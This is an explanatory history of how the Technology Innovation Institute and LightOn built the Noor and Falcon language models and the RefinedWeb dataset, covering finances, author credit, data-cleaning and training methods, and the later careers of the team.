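# The Technology Innovation Institute, LightOn and the Team Behind the First Falcon Models

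## How TII and LightOn came to work together

Falcon is a family of large language models that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, began to release in 2023. *Falcon 40B*, TII's web page about the best-known version, reports that the model reached the top of a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face within a week of its launch, and calls it "home-grown". Yet the June 2023 preprint on Falcon's training data lists five authors as affiliated with LightOn, a small company in Paris.

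A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and "40B" means 40 billion of them. Most of the expense is in pretraining, the first stage, when the network learns from general text before anyone adapts it to a task. A model is open-weight if its owner lets anyone download the parameters under a stated licence. TII, which is part of the government's Advanced Technology Research Council, released Falcon 40B this way in May 2023, as Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023).

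Two months earlier, TII had said in *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM* (2023) that Falcon was built by its AI Cross-Center Unit, "the team behind building Noor". TII made Noor, an Arabic model, with LightOn, so the history of Falcon begins with Noor.

### From optical processors to language models

Igor Carron, Laurent Daudet, Sylvain Gigan and Florent Krzakala founded LightOn in 2016 to build an optical processor that would handle data for AI quickly and with little energy. In its *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), the registration document for its stock-market listing, LightOn dates its turn to language models to a strategic decision in 2020. The change appears to have been slower than that. According to the accounts in the same document, LightOn still booked €459,000 in 2022 from the French public investment bank Bpifrance for work on part-optical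 servers, and €105,000 from the European Union for other optical research, against total sales of €1.8 million. During its first year with TII, LightOn was therefore still working on both optics and language models, and it dropped the optical work only later, in favour of a software product. It was also small, with 25 people at the end of 2022, 18 of them in technology.

LightOn says it developed twelve language models between 2020 and 2024. The earliest it names is PAGnol, a French text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. LightOn trained it in 2021 on the public supercomputer Jean Zay, with a team from the French computing institute Inria. In early 2022 came Lyra-fr, a French model with 10 billion parameters, and RITA, a group of smaller models that generate protein sequences. LightOn developed RITA with researchers at Oxford and Harvard Medical School.

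The company also took part in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model built by more than a thousand researchers in a collaboration named BigScience. LightOn says it contributed to the modelling, architecture and training. Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay, two of the five LightOn authors on the Falcon preprint, co-wrote a 2022 study with BigScience researchers on model architecture (how the network is laid out) and pretraining objectives (what it is trained to predict). Anyone planning a model like Falcon has to decide both before the main training run.

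When TII and LightOn signed their agreement in December 2021, PAGnol was the only finished model among those that LightOn names. LightOn did not yet have a large model of its own, but its staff had taken one from raw text to a working system on a shared supercomputer, experience that few companies of its size had at the time.

### The memorandum of December 2021

TII (2021) announced on 23 December 2021 that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with LightOn to build the "NOOR platform". The photograph of the signing shows Mérouane Debbah, TII's chief researcher for AI and telecoms systems, between Carron, LightOn's chief executive, and Daudet, its chief technology officer. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do and leaves the obligations to a later contract. The announcement includes no price, duration or terms for who would own the results.

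The platform was to cover the whole life of a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. It would collect, filter and curate text, spread the training over many processors, run the finished model and specialise it for particular jobs. TII wanted to give its other research centres access to such models and mentioned climate change and drug development as possible uses. The first product would be the largest Arabic language model yet.

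TII also advertised the platform as "exascale", which means at least 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. Debbah's (2022) lecture slides, *Energy Bill of Extreme-scale language models*, list 160 Nvidia A100 processors for training Noor, each with an effective speed of about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Their combined speed was about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly a sixtieth of exascale.

The announcement describes LightOn's role more clearly than TII's. TII wrote that it would "leverage LightOn's know-how in large language models" to build up its own expertise, so the plan was for LightOn to teach as well as build. Debbah spoke of LightOn's skill in combining supercomputing with AI. For TII's part, the announcement gives only a purpose and a set of future users, but the later papers on Noor show that the main training cluster belonged to TII's side.

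### Noor

TII launched the first model, Noor, less than four months later, on 13 April 2022. In *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022), TII said Noor had 10 billion parameters and called it the world's largest Arabic language model. Noor followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-3, which continues a text one token at a time, but added some newer refinements, such as a better way to encode each word's position. The training text combined web pages with books, poetry, news and technical material, and an automatic filter removed spam and poor writing. TII expected people to use the model for summaries, chatbots and personalised marketing, and said it could carry out varied tasks from plain instructions. The announcement includes no test results for these uses.

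TII credited LightOn in one sentence, as the company with which its researchers had "joined forces on this initiative", and credited its own staff with the substance of the work. The December announcement had included the pipeline for crawling, filtering and curating text in the joint platform. In April, TII said that "researchers at TII" had designed the pipeline and that its specialists had built the services for training and running the model. All four people it quoted were from TII. Debbah's statement reused a sentence from the December announcement but omitted "LightOn's" before "know-how in large language models". One of the four, the doctoral student Abdulaziz Alshamsi, thanked "researchers and trainers" and mentioned training workshops, but did not identify the trainers.

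*A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the following month, gives LightOn more prominence, describing Noor as a continuing cooperation between TII and LightOn. Four of the five authors worked at TII, and the fifth was Launay of LightOn. To estimate the project's emissions, they had to list what it consumed, and the result is the best public description of how the two teams worked.

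They began with small trial models of 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on a supercomputer in Luxembourg, to choose the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), test the data and measure how performance grows with size. The main models had about 1.5, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the team trained each on 150 billion tokens. The smallest ran in Luxembourg and the others on the project's own cluster. For the amount of computation Lakim and colleagues use a standard approximation,

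C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the largest model this gives 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁹), or about 1.2 × 10²² operations. They put that at 33,000 hours of work for a single A100, which would be some nine days for all 160. Falcon 40B, with its trillion tokens, needed about twenty times as much by the same formula. Noor was a rehearsal on a modest scale.

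Falcon was also trained on more text for its size, at 25 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 12 for the largest Noor. The change was based on DeepMind's 2022 finding, already cited in Debbah's slides, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

These figures do not match the launch announcement, which describes a 10-billion-parameter model that is not in the paper's list and gives the number of processors as 128, while the slides give 160. Lakim and colleagues still called the project ongoing in May, so TII may have launched an earlier or intermediate version, but neither partner has explained the difference.

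The team downloaded 21 editions (about 210 terabytes) of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and ran them through software that removes duplicates, identifies the language and scores the quality of the writing. It kept the results in every language, not only Arabic. Lakim and colleagues remark that future projects could share the cost, and that for widely used languages there would be enough text even for a model with a trillion parameters. They name no such project, but by the spring of 2022 the partners had a working method for turning raw web pages into training text, and enough material for a model much larger than Noor and in other languages.

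The paper also hints at how many people were involved. To calculate the electricity that laptops used, it roughly estimates that six scientists worked full time for six months. Debbah adds that four scientists made three return trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi, but he does not say whether they were from TII or LightOn. Their flights made up 18% of the project's 36.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These details suggest that a handful of people did much of the work, some of it face to face.

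### The customer in LightOn's accounts

Neither partner has published a contract. The best evidence about payment comes from LightOn's stock-market listing in November 2024. LightOn (2024) mentions "a research institute in EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) as an early customer of Forge in the press release for the share offer. Since 2022, LightOn has used the name Forge to sell its help with building models, which consists of a licence for its data and training tools and its engineers' time. The customer finds and pays for the computers. In the registration document, LightOn adds that the institute wanted one of the best-performing foundation models and received access to the Forge code, and that the project produced a model with more than a hundred billion parameters.

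LightOn's account of Forge does not name the institute, but the evidence strongly suggests that it was TII. TII is a research institute in the right region, had been LightOn's declared partner since 2021, and in 2023 released Falcon-180B, a model of the right size. Elsewhere, LightOn writes openly about TII as the maker of Falcon 40B, on which LightOn built the first versions of its own model, Alfred.

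Linking the institute to LightOn's income takes a further step. These are the company's figures for the two years:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | €1.85 million | €7.97 million |
| Revenue from outside France | €1.68 million | €7.87 million |
| Revenue from services | €1.78 million | €2.44 million |
| Revenue from licences | €0.07 million | €5.53 million |
| Share of the largest customer | 85% | 95% |
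| Cost of outside staff | €0.41 million | €0.45 million |

LightOn attributes the jump in 2023 mainly to completing and delivering a language model for a foreign client under Forge. The only other foreign Forge customer it describes is a Silicon Valley company that used the tools for four months, which can hardly have been the largest customer two years running. If the largest customer was the institute, and the institute was TII, then going by the percentages, TII brought LightOn about €1.6 million in 2022 and €7.6 million in 2023. That increase would account for LightOn's move from a small loss to a profit of €3.7 million.

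The split between the years is weak evidence of when the work took place, because LightOn records service income as the work advances but licence income all at once, on the day the customer receives access. The €5.5 million in licences therefore shows that the customer received access in 2023 to something engineers may have spent much longer building. LightOn describes Forge licences as flat-fee and unlimited in time. Those terms would suit a customer that meant to continue without LightOn, though LightOn does not give that as the reason for the sale.

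It is unclear who owned the code afterwards, and only the contract could settle the question. LightOn writes that Forge customers are meant to own and operate the models they build, and its accounting notes describe its licences as transferring both the right of use and the intellectual property right to the customer. Yet LightOn continued to sell Forge to others and treats the code base as its own asset. Both could be true if the customer owned the finished model, or a copy of the tools, while LightOn kept the original.

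The table's entry for the cost of outside staff shows that LightOn deployed some of its employees on the foreign client's project through an umbrella company, a firm that formally employs workers on behalf of others. The entry does not include their names or where they worked. Because of this arrangement, the employer named on a payslip or a paper does not reliably show whose team a person belonged to.

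The dates are just as incomplete. LightOn states that the contract with its largest customer is over and that the foreign project ended in 2023, but gives no month. The important contracts section of its registration document covers only agreements from 2024 with Orange and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It is also not public whether Noor and Falcon fell under one contract or two, so it is unknown when a partnership on an Arabic model became an order for a much larger model.

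## Who built RefinedWeb and Falcon, and which parts

LightOn's accounts do not name the employees who worked for its foreign client. Two research papers on Falcon do include names. One, from June 2023, covers RefinedWeb, the filtered web text that supplied most of the training data, and the other, from November 2023, covers the models.

### The author lists

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023), a preprint, lists nine authors. Five are from LightOn: Guilherme Penedo, Daniel Hesslow, Alessandro Cappelli, Baptiste Pannier and Julien Launay, who also lists a laboratory at the École normale supérieure. The other four, Quentin Malartic, Ruxandra Cojocaru, Hamza Alobeidli and Ebtesam Almazrouei, are from TII. The datasheet at the back, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins, names TII as RefinedWeb's creator and funder.

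Penedo and colleagues also submitted the paper to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The first page of that version names no institution except TII. Footnote numbers still divide the authors into the same two groups, but the page doesn't explain what the numbers mean.

In November, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) listed fourteen authors alphabetically under a single affiliation, TII. The list includes all nine June authors and adds Mérouane Debbah and Abdulaziz Alshamsi, both of whom TII had quoted at the launch of Noor, as well as Etienne Goffinet, Daniele Mazzotta and Badreddine Noune. For the last three, the shared TII affiliation is weak evidence of who employed them. The acknowledgements thank Amazon's cloud team and eight other people, but not LightOn.

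TII had left LightOn out of its publicity for Falcon, starting with its March 2023 announcement. That announcement quotes three people, all from TII, and describes Almazrouei, the director of TII's AI Cross-Center Unit, as project lead for language models. Of these four documents, only the June preprint lists anyone as a LightOn employee.

The change in the lists shows how public credit was given, but little about who did which work. The appendix to the November paper is a much better guide to that.

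### The division of labour

In that appendix, Almazrouei and colleagues divide the work into thirteen tasks. In the table below, a dagger marks each of the five LightOn authors, and brackets contain specialities noted in the appendix.

| Task | People |
|---|---|
| Training code | Pannier†, Hesslow† |
| Web data | Penedo†, Cojocaru (multilingual data), Malartic (data quality), Cappelli†, Alobeidli |
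| Curated data | Cappelli†, Goffinet (code), Malartic, Cojocaru, Alshamsi (books) |
| Running the finished model | Hesslow†, Pannier†, Penedo† (deployment) |
| Infrastructure | Mazzotta, Goffinet, Penedo† |
| Hardware correctness | Pannier†, Launay†, Hesslow† |
| Pretraining | Pannier†, Launay†, Hesslow† |
| Data experiments | Launay†, Cojocaru (order of the data), Cappelli†, Malartic (fine-grained filters), Hesslow† |
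| Architecture experiments | Launay†, Hesslow†, Goffinet, Malartic (training objectives), Pannier†, Noune (optimizers) |
| Finetuning | Malartic, Cappelli†, Goffinet (code), Penedo† (human evaluation), Pannier† (long texts), Launay† |
| Evaluation | Launay†, Hesslow†, Malartic |
| Writing the paper | Launay†, Hesslow†, Cappelli†, Pannier†, Almazrouei |
| Leadership | Launay†, Almazrouei, Debbah |

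Pannier and Hesslow wrote the training code, and they ran the pretraining with Launay. The table lists only LightOn authors for these two tasks, for hardware correctness and for running the finished model. Every task includes at least one of the five LightOn authors, and together they fill 32 of the table's 52 places. That count is crude because it gives a few weeks of work the same weight as a year.

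The others also did hands-on work. Malartic has six entries, more than either Cappelli or Penedo, and is listed first under finetuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular uses. Mazzotta is listed first under infrastructure. The first person listed for a task may have done the most, since the names are not in alphabetical order, but the appendix does not explain the order. Cojocaru handled the multilingual data (8% of Falcon's planned training text), Goffinet the code (3%) and Alshamsi the books (6%).

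People from both groups led the project. Besides leadership, Launay is listed for seven other contributions, most of them technical, while Almazrouei is listed only for writing the paper and Debbah for nothing else. This is the participants' own account, and four of the five people who wrote the paper came from the LightOn group. But it appeared under TII's name, with TII's two project leaders as co-authors, so it is hard to dismiss as only LightOn's version.

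### From web pages to training text

Penedo is listed first under web data, the part of Falcon that departed most from common practice. DeepMind's 2022 finding on model size and data implied that a model as large as GPT-3 needs about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the largest public English datasets then held. Developers usually mixed web pages with curated sources such as books and research papers, because they thought web text alone was too low in quality. But curated sources are limited, and each needs its own preparation. Penedo and colleagues set out to clean web pages so thoroughly that a model would not need curated sources.

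The RefinedWeb team started from Common Crawl, the web archive that had already supplied data for Noor. They used every edition from 2008 to early 2023 and cleaned the pages strictly.

The first filter checks only web addresses. It removes pages on a blocklist of 4.6 million entries, nearly all of them adult sites, and pages whose addresses contain suspect words. The team checked the most frequent matches by hand and found that fewer than a hundred wrong entries, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, accounted for a significant part of what the list blocked. The team also excluded Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and other sources common in curated collections, so that these could not explain a good result. About 98 of every 100 pages pass this filter.

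A program named trafilatura then extracts the main text from each page's raw code, leaving out menus and advertisements. A small classifier identifies the text's language. After the team discards pages in other languages or with no clear language, 48 remain.

Three rounds of filtering reduce the 48 to 23. The first removes pages that repeat the same lines or phrases, leaving 36. The second removes pages of abnormal length or with too many symbols, mostly machine-written spam, leaving 30. Both use rules that DeepMind devised for its Gopher model. The team devised the last round itself, which deletes stray lines such as "3 likes" or "sign-in" and drops the whole page if they make up more than 5% of its words. Noor's software had scored writing quality, but here the team relied on fixed rules and used a trained model only to detect language, because trained quality filters can also remove text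 by or about minorities.

Removing duplicates leaves just under 12. The team measured what was left in tokens from the filtering stage on, so the later figures only roughly match page counts.

The first of the two deduplication methods, MinHash, finds pages that are nearly the same, such as copies of a licence in which only the names differ. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Calculating *s* for every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so the program estimates it. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability *s*.

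The program repeats this with 9,000 hash functions and sorts the results into *b* buckets of *r* hashes each. If two pages agree on every hash in at least one bucket, it treats them as duplicates. One bucket agrees with probability *s^r*, so the probability of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

RefinedWeb used 450 buckets of 20 hashes. For two pages with a similarity of 0.75, *s^r* is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.0032, and P, the probability of a match, is 76%. P is above 99% at a similarity of 0.8 and about 0.04% at 0.5, so the method catches nearly all close copies and rarely matches pages that only partly overlap.

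The main text of both versions of the paper reverses these two numbers, giving 20 buckets of 450 hashes. With those settings, even pages that were 99% alike would match only about one time in five. The technical appendix to the preprint gives 450 buckets of 20, as does *The FineWeb Datasets*, a later paper that also has Penedo as its first author.

The second method removes every copy of any passage of more than 50 tokens that recurs word for word. In early trials with small models, this step alone raised the average test score from 43.5% to 47.2%. MinHash alone raised it to 46.6%, and the two together raised it to 47.1%, so adding MinHash to the second method brought no measurable gain. MinHash was still useful because it was less demanding to run on a large scale and shrank the data by nearly 40% before the exact search, which has to hold all the text in memory at once.

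The team could not compare the whole archive with itself, even with up to 20,000 processor cores. It therefore split the archive into 100 parts, cleaned them one after another, and kept a list of the web addresses it had already used.

RefinedWeb contained about 10 billion pages, or five trillion tokens. The team released 600 billion of those tokens and wrote that it had no plans to share the full version. It did not release the cleaning software either.

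### The test against other datasets

To judge the cleaned text, Penedo and colleagues trained small models of two sizes, changing only the data within each size. The models with about a billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens, and those with three billion parameters trained on 60 billion. The scores below are average accuracies on six English question sets, with no worked examples in the prompt. C4 and OSCAR are public datasets drawn from Common Crawl, and The Pile is the best-known public collection of curated text.

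| Training data | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| OSCAR (2021) | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| OSCAR (2022) | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| RefinedWeb, filtered but not deduplicated | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |

Penedo and colleagues concluded that RefinedWeb beat both the other web datasets and The Pile. Almazrouei and colleagues were more careful in the Falcon paper, where they estimated that such scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.69 points. RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile, 2.8 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger, is well beyond that. Its lead over C4 is 0.5 and 0.2 points, which they call too small to be conclusive. The practical argument for RefinedWeb over C4 was size, because C4 has only about 360 billion tokens and Falcon-180B needed 3.5 trillion.

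When Penedo and colleagues applied their own filters and deduplication to C4, the smaller model reached 56.4%, slightly above RefinedWeb. Deduplication improved every dataset they tried. Filtering helped most of them but slightly harmed the 2022 version of OSCAR, so the filtering rules may need adjusting for each source.

The team repeated the comparison with longer training. Models with about a billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens, scored 59.8% with RefinedWeb and 57.8% with The Pile on a somewhat different set of questions. These models are small, and the questions test ordinary language. They don't cover programming or mathematics, and the team doubted that web pages would be enough for those subjects.

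RefinedWeb supplied 84% of Falcon's planned training mixture, including the 8% in European languages other than English. The rest was books, online conversations, code and technical writing. In the team's trials, replacing web text with books, conversations or technical writing never clearly raised the scores, and too many books or technical papers lowered them. The team added a small amount anyway, hoping to make the models useful for a wider range of tasks.

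### Gigatron and the training runs

Work on the data pipeline and the training code began in August 2022, four months after the launch of Noor. Training started in December, before the team had finished processing Common Crawl or knew how much text it would yield. Starting this early limited what the team could change later. For example, a later version of the pipeline collected far more code, but the share of code stayed at 3% because the models were already in training.

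Amazon said in a press release that TII trained Falcon 40B on Amazon's cloud (*Falcon 40B Takes Flight*, Al Bawaba, 2023). The team chose rented machines to save money. Each had eight Nvidia A100 processors, and the links between machines carried 50 gigabits a second per processor, a quarter of the rate in the best clusters. The open-source training programs of the time did not suit this setup, so the team built its own, Gigatron, on the PyTorch software library.

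Gigatron divides the work in three ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices within each layer among the eight processors of one machine. They exchange results constantly and need the fastest links.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different machines, which pass intermediate results along.
- Data parallelism makes many copies of this whole arrangement, gives each copy different text and combines the corrections that they calculate.

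The team trained Falcon-180B on 4,096 processors (8 × 8 × 64). They ran 64 copies of the model, divided each copy's layers into eight groups, and ran each group on a machine with eight processors.

Memory was the other constraint. Training takes 20 bytes per parameter, of which 16 belong to the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the parameters. A full copy of Falcon-180B would therefore need 3,600 gigabytes. Gigatron shares the optimizer's data among the copies, so that with *D* copies the requirement falls to

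4 + 16/D bytes per parameter.

With 64 copies, this is 4.25 bytes per parameter, or 765 gigabytes for each copy of Falcon-180B. The architecture also saved memory. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read, and Falcon shares them among groups of attention heads. For a text of 2,048 tokens, this cut the memory they take up in Falcon-180B from 10 gigabytes to 335 megabytes, with little loss of accuracy in small trials.

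The contributions appendix lists hardware correctness separately because some processors always fail at this scale. Running 4,096 processors for one day adds up to more than eleven years of use. Most of the faults were corrupted memory, which could produce invalid numbers without any error code, so the team ran large test multiplications each time training started to find bad processors. Training was fairly stable. When the model's error suddenly jumped, the team went back to the last saved version and skipped a billion tokens of training data.

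These are the figures that Almazrouei and colleagues give for the three models. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day.

| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| A100 processors | 384 | 384 | up to 4,096 |
| Computation, in petaflop-days | 730 | 2,800 | 43,500 |

Falcon-180B took more than fifteen times as much computation as Falcon-40B, and about three hundred times as much as the largest Noor. According to *tiiuae-falcon-40b*, an entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, training Falcon-40B took two months, which is consistent with a start in December and TII's announcement in March. All three Falcon training runs ended in the first half of 2023, though TII released Falcon-180B later.

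Almazrouei and colleagues write almost entirely about pretraining and leave alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless, to future work. They did run one finetuning trial, in which they adapted Falcon-40B with several sets of instructions and asked 15 people to rate the answers to 250 prompts without knowing which version had produced them. The raters' least favorite version had the best score on a standard language test.

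## Where the original team went

The last of the three Falcon training runs ended in the first half of 2023, and the LightOn group broke up within months. Launay, Hesslow, Pannier and Cappelli founded Adaptive ML that autumn. Penedo went to Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download and ran the ranking that Falcon 40B had topped.

### Leaving LightOn and TII

French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week*, a profile of Adaptive ML written after its first funding round, gives the fullest account of the moves. Launay, Hesslow, Pannier, Cappelli and Axel Marmet met at LightOn and later worked together on Falcon at TII. Several of them joined Hugging Face's Amsterdam office in the summer of 2023, while Hugging Face was adding Falcon to its platform. In the autumn the group left to start Adaptive ML and brought in a sixth founder, Olivier Cruchant, a former engineer at Amazon's cloud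 division. Marmet and Cruchant are thanked in the Falcon paper but not listed as authors.

If those dates are right, four of the paper's fourteen authors had already left to start their own company when the paper appeared in November 2023. It listed TII as everyone's affiliation, but researchers often list the institution where they did the work, so this doesn't show that the four were still at TII or that TII had ever employed them.

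In the Fortune article *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup*, Kahn (2024) does not name LightOn but writes that Launay and Hesslow had worked at "an AI hardware startup in Paris" and later worked with Pannier in the TII team that built Falcon. The start-up is almost certainly LightOn, which began with optical processors. But the June 2023 preprint lists Pannier under LightOn as well, so French Tech Journal's version fits the documents of the time better. *Adaptive ML*, a company profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, describes the founders as alumni of LightOn and Hugging Face and does not mention TII. The three versions are compatible if the founders worked on TII's project while LightOn employed them. LightOn's use of an umbrella company for staff on its foreign client's project also suggests this.

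LightOn mentions the departures once in its listing documents, without giving names. In the section on staff risks in its 2024 registration document, it gives an example of key employees joining a competitor or starting a competing business: five people had recently left and created their own company. That matches the number of founders whom French Tech Journal places at LightOn. The five LightOn authors on the RefinedWeb preprint are a slightly different group, with Penedo instead of Marmet. LightOn warns investors that it could lose know-how and source code through such departures, but does not say whether it lost either in this case. Including Penedo, six people left LightOn, which had 18 technical staff at the end of 2022. If all six were on its payroll then, it lost a third of its technical staff.

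On TII's side, Debbah became a senior adviser on AI at the institute in 2023 and took a professorship at Khalifa University, also in Abu Dhabi. There he founded a research centre for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and his group built TelecomGPT, a language model for the telecoms industry. In 2026 the university made him head of its new Digital Future Institute.

### Adaptive ML

Launay told French Tech Journal that the idea for Adaptive ML came from talking to companies that had tried language models but could not get the performance they wanted and saw no way to reach it. The founders responded by working on alignment, a later stage of training that the Falcon team had mostly put off.

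In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Hiring people to rank answers is expensive, and their judgements may be too crude for a particular business. According to Kahn, Adaptive ML wanted to use what a company's own staff or customers do after they read an answer, which can be more informative than a paid evaluator's rating. A second AI model could also judge the answers in place of people. The software then compares versions of the model on live users and measures business results, such as whether a customer's query was resolved.

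All this works only with open-weight models or models that a company has built itself, not with those that OpenAI or Anthropic offer only as a service, because the software has to change the parameters. Bryan Offutt of Index Ventures, the lead investor, thought that detailed explanations from users would be the most valuable feedback, but that asking for them after every answer would annoy people.

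Adaptive ML announced its first large investment, a $20 million seed round, in March 2024, when it had nine employees in Paris and New York. Kahn cites an earlier report in The Information that the round valued the company at $100 million. In a job advertisement two years later, Adaptive ML (2026) still described itself as live with its "first enterprise customers". One of them, the telephone company AT&T, used the software to summarise about 900,000 call transcripts a day, according to AI Engineer.

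On 30 June 2026, Datadog (2026) announced that it had bought Adaptive ML, which had been independent for less than three years. Datadog sells software that monitors other companies' servers and applications, and the Adaptive ML team was to join its research laboratory and train models for that work. Launay explained the sale by saying that the hardest part had always been "production scale", not the algorithm, and that Datadog had a continuous stream of data from real systems. Lê-Quôc's post for customers, *Datadog acquires Adaptive ML*, described the aim as moving from agents that investigate and raise alerts to systems that learn and act. Chowdhry's *Datadog Acquires Adaptive ML* noted that the companies did not disclose the price.

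### FineWeb

Penedo kept working on web data at Hugging Face, where his main project was FineWeb, a public dataset. It began as an attempt to "reproduce and extend" RefinedWeb, according to the project's technical report, *FineWeb*. The RefinedWeb team had kept its cleaning software and most of the data private, so the Hugging Face team wrote new software, datatrove, and published it with the data in 2024.

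The early steps, from blocking adult sites to applying DeepMind's filtering rules, are nearly the same as in RefinedWeb. These steps reduced 96 snapshots of Common Crawl to about 36 trillion tokens.

Deduplication is where the two datasets differ most. FineWeb keeps MinHash but drops RefinedWeb's search for passages repeated word for word. It also uses 112 hash functions, in 14 buckets of 8, where RefinedWeb used 9,000. Two pages with similarity *s* therefore match with probability

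P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The table compares the two settings.

| Similarity of two pages | Match in RefinedWeb | Match in FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 92% |

Both target pages that are about 75% alike, but FineWeb's cut-off is less sharp, so it misses more close copies and matches more pages that only partly overlap. Hugging Face accepted this because each hash takes computing time and storage.

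The team got a more surprising result when it tested how much to deduplicate. It first compared all 96 snapshots with one another, starting from the newest and removing from each older one any text that had already appeared. The oldest snapshots lost about 90% of their text, and four trillion tokens remained in all. A model trained on a sample of these tokens scored hardly better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

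In the FineWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues looked at a single snapshot from 2013 to find out why. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the procedure had kept and another on text it had discarded, after removing duplicates within the discarded text. The discarded text gave the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. If a page never reappears in ten years of snapshots, it may well be because nobody thought it worth keeping or copying.

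The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing very large groups of copies, some with hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing small groups does harm. This result qualifies the RefinedWeb paper's finding that deduplication improved every dataset. That project's compromise of cleaning Common Crawl in 100 separate parts may therefore have protected the data.

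FineWeb now matched RefinedWeb, but C4, Google's much smaller dataset from 2019, still led on some tests. This is consistent with the Falcon paper's caution about RefinedWeb's tiny lead over C4. The FineWeb team adopted all but one of C4's filters and then looked for new ones. Its failed experiment had produced a worse version of the same snapshots, which the team could compare with the better one. It measured more than fifty properties of the text, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, and looked for those that differed most between the two versions. This produced 17 possible filters, three of which clearly raised the scores in trials.

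The finished FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens. Models with just under two billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens, performed better with it than with the other public web datasets, including RefinedWeb. Hugging Face published the full results, but its report doesn't give a figure for the lead over RefinedWeb. Separate deduplication had only matched RefinedWeb's performance, so the lead must come from the later filters. The team chose those filters using the same kind of tests as in the final comparison, which may overstate FineWeb's lead somewhat. FineWeb also has about 25 times as many public tokens as RefinedWeb.

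To make FineWeb-Edu, the team used a trained quality filter, which the RefinedWeb team had avoided on principle. Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 model rate 500,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier on most of the ratings, and discarded every page the classifier scored below 3. That removed 92% of FineWeb. Models trained on the remaining 1.3 trillion tokens did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and slightly worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

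Penedo and colleagues say in their conclusion that adding books or speech transcripts might improve both datasets further, and they caution that they ran most experiments on a small scale. They therefore leave open whether web text alone is best, which had been RefinedWeb's central claim.

### From web pages to robots

Penedo and Hynek Kydlíček, a co-author of FineWeb, went on to build FineWeb2, which covers more than a thousand languages, and FinePDFs, a dataset of text from PDF files. They left Hugging Face after roughly three years, according to *Macrodata* (2026), in which the lead investor, Air Street Capital, announced their new company, Macrodata Labs. The company raised $4 million in June 2026 from investors including Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and co-author of FineWeb.

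Kydlíček did not help build RefinedWeb, although Air Street Capital names RefinedWeb and FineWeb and credits him and Penedo with having built "that data". He is not among RefinedWeb's nine authors, and Penedo says in Tech.eu's *Robotics has a data problem. Macrodata Labs wants to solve it* (2026) that the two met at Hugging Face, after Falcon.

Macrodata Labs prepares data for training robots. Penedo says he moved to robotics because it is "the next major frontier for AI" and has the same trouble with raw data that language models had, on a larger scale. Fairly simple rules can do much of the cleaning for text, but video needs interpretation. Before a robot can learn from a video of someone washing dishes, a person or a model has to divide it into steps such as picking up a plate and rinsing it, estimate where the hands are, and translate their movements into those of a robot.

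The company's first product, Refiner, is a free software library for such tasks, and customers can pay to run it on rented computers. Macrodata Labs says Refiner's functions include automatic quality checks, hand tracking and scoring demonstrations. The company is legally American, which Penedo says is largely for fundraising, but it works from France.

### LightOn after Falcon

LightOn turned Falcon into a product the same summer that members of the group moved to Hugging Face. On 31 July 2023, it released Alfred-40B-0723, a version of Falcon-40B trained with human feedback on public datasets and examples annotated by its own staff. In *Introducing Alfred-40B-0723* (2023), LightOn called it the first version of Falcon made with this method, which Adaptive ML set out to improve a few months later. The announcement doesn't name the developers. Given the date, some of those who left may have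 worked on Alfred, so it is weak evidence of what LightOn could do without them.

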